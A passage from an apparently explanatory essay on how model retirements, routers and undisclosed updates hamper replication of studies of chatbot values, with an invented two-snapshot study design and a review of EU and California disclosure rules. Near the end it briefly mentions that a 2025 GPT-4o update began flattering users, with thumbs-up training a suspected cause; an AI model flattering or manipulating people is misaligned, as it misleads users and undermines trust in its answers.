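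OpenAI said in its announcement that nothing in the API was changing "at this time". The dated snapshots stayed, but OpenAI shut down the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February, as it had announced earlier. Within four days, outsiders lost access to both the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o and the closest thing to it in the API. The dated snapshots were a poor substitute in research on values, because they had scored higher than ChatGPT-4o on universalism and benevolence in *Value Portrait*.

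Old conversations stayed in users' accounts, but according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with users' own instructions) moved to newer models. If a participant in a long-term study reopened a GPT-4o chat in March, a different model continued it. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April, so a university with such an account had seven more weeks to rerun some of its tests. However, those tests would have run GPT-4o under a custom GPT's instructions, which may differ from the ordinary app's.

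In January, researchers could easily test a user's claim that GPT-4o was warmer than GPT-5.2 by sending both models the same messages in the app. Now they have only saved transcripts, which people may have kept because the replies were unusually warm.

### Why stored weights are not enough

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of models used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcript with the company's analysis.

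Preserving a model's weights prevents an irreversible loss, but it doesn't let outsiders repeat a study. Suppose a 2024 study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 45% of a set of political statements, and a critic suspects that the wording pushed the model towards "agree". The critic would need to reverse the wording and send it to the same model, which is impossible if only Anthropic can run it. An interview with the model doesn't help either, because it contains answers to other questions. To restore what users saw, even Anthropic would also need the system prompt, filters and serving software, which its promise doesn't mention.

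thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but wanted some form of access to old models as well. Anthropic's objection is cost, which it says rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. In the LessWrong comments on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, readers disagreed about whether occasional access would be cheaper. One expected that restarting a model from time to time would cost nearly as much as running it continuously. Another thought most of the expense came from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would cost very little unless the old software was hard to set up.

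The second reader is probably right about computing. A model that runs one day a month needs about 3% of the server time of one that runs every day. Engineers would still have to keep its old software working on new hardware, and neither reader had figures for that work. A monthly research day would be enough for most replications, because researchers could prepare their questions in advance.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app after its retirement in January 2026, and that API customers can apply for access. Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally but has not promised similar access to other models. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but few university groups could probably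 afford it.

Researchers who can't access a model depend on its saved answers. Stanford (2024) publishes the prompts, settings and answers from a safety test of GPT-3.5's June 2023 snapshot, in files dated two or three days before OpenAI removed the snapshot. In October 2026 someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for this kind of archive for the same snapshot. Like the answers that Chen and colleagues published, the Stanford archive covers only the questions already asked. Such archives should also be kept outside the provider's platform, because on 30 November 2026 OpenAI is due to close the tools in which customers stored prompts and ran evaluations.

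### An invented study of changed values

Suppose a company's chatbot ran snapshot A until 10 September and has run snapshot B since. Researchers gave the chatbot 50 political statements in August, and it agreed with 40% of them. In late September it agreed with 52%. The researchers want to know whether the new snapshot caused the rise.

In August, they also called A through the API by its dated name. They saved every prompt, answer and response field, with the time and the account. They also asked 50 control questions about uncontroversial facts, such as which of two cities is larger.

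In late September, they call A and B in random order over the same two weeks, with the same prompts and settings. They submit each statement 20 times to each snapshot, always in a new conversation, which gives 1,000 answers per snapshot. In the app, they submit each statement once from each of twelve accounts with memory switched off.

| Step | Result | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
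| Call A again through the API | 41% agreement, 40% in August | The researchers' scoring or the company's servers changed the result |
| Call A and B in the same two weeks | A 41%, B 49% | Something other than the model changed between August and September |
| Check the model field of every answer | Always the requested snapshot | A redirect or fallback that the company records |
| Repeat the control questions | 98% correct for both | A general fault, or answers in a format the software can't read |
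| Count refusals separately | A 4%, B 6% | B only seems to agree more because it refuses different questions |
| Compare the app accounts | 42% to 62%, average 52% | One unusual account produced the rise |

The API difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12. It applies to these 50 statements, not to politics in general. Refusals can't explain all of it, because counting every statement A refused as agreement would give A a score of 45%, still below B's 49%.

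The accounts differ about as much as chance would produce with 50 answers each, so there is no sign of an A/B test. A test on one or two of the accounts could still easily go unnoticed.

They can attribute 8 points to the change from A to B, including any filter that the company applies only to B. But the app's score rose by 12 points. The other 4 might come from the app's system prompt or router, or from chance, since each month's app score is based on only 600 answers and the margin of error on those 4 points is about 7.

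If the company publishes its system prompts, the researchers can separate the prompt from the snapshot by testing all four combinations through the API:

| | August prompt | September prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A | 40% | 43% |
| Snapshot B | 48% | 52% |

Switching from snapshot A to B adds 8 points under the August prompt and 9 under the September one, or 8.5 on average. Changing the prompt adds 3 points with A and 4 with B, or 3.5 on average. The two averages add up to the app's 12-point rise. With 4,000 answers for each combination, the margin of error on each average is about 1.5 points, so the prompt had a real effect. The researchers still don't know which part of B's training produced the 8.5-point increase.

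None of this works after the company retires A. A group that wants to compare GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, the replacement OpenAI recommends, has until 11 December 2026 to do so.

Published guidelines require some of these details. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for medical studies that use language models, includes the model's name and version, the prompts, and settings such as temperature. CHART, another 2025 guideline, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice and adds the date when the researchers sent their questions. The date is essential for a study of an app, because readers can look it up in the company's release notes. For ChatGPT, researchers should also report the subscription plan, the menu choice and the model label on each answer. They can't report a router version that the company never disclosed, even if a guideline requires it.

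### When a modified model triggers a legal duty

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying Code of Practice as voluntary guidance on how to comply. Companies that sign it commit to "keeping up-to-date model documentation" (European Commission, 2025). The documentation must cover updated versions of a model, and companies must keep the earlier documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

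An ordinary update can therefore leave a written record, but mainly one that the EU's AI Office and companies building products on the model can see. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information. A researcher who wants to find out when ChatGPT's values changed has no right to see the record.

Stricter rules apply to the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories assess a model's "systemic risks" before putting it on the market. They assess them again under certain conditions, mainly if they have reason to think their earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks, so an update that made a model much more manipulative could require a new assessment,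 but one that made it agree with 10% more statements about taxes almost certainly would not.

The chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", so a new router doesn't count as a new model. But companies should also consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when a model answers. If a router started sending far more messages to a reasoning model, the company might have to reconsider the risks. For an A/B test, the chapter requires lighter evaluations at points that the company defines, which can include when more users get access. These evaluations don't involve informing the people in the test.

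Even the results of a full assessment may stay private. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, with an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The Code requires a changelog with dates and version numbers for the company's safety framework, but a public changelog for the model would be more useful to researchers.

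California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer that deploys a new model of this size, or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report must include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

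The law doesn't define "substantially modified", and large developers have to describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification counts. A company could reasonably choose a rule based on dangerous capabilities, under which an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 would not count. If such an update did count, the report would at least give researchers an official release date, but the developer wouldn't have to mention that the model had started to flatter people.

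Changing a router doesn't modify a model, so SB 53 doesn't require a report unless the change also brings a new or substantially modified model into use. It is less clear whether an A/B test of such a model requires one. Under the law, "deploy" means making a model available to others for use, which includes a test on 2% of users. But the definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Users in the test want help with their work, while the company wants to evaluate the model, and the law doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The exception most naturally covers external safety testers, but a company could argue that it also covers an A/B test.

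An older California law may apply to more changes. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, it requires developers to publish documentation about the training data for each generative AI system or service and for each "substantial modification". That includes updates that materially change how a service performs, so a retrained router might count. Developers have to describe only the data. Had the law been in effect for the April 2025 update, this documentation might have revealed that OpenAI had begun training on thumbs-up ratings, one of the suspected causes of the flattery.

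SB 53 also has a redaction rule that would suit a public change log. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A log entry such as "biology filter changed on 6 August, details withheld for security" would give attackers little help but would still let researchers date the change.
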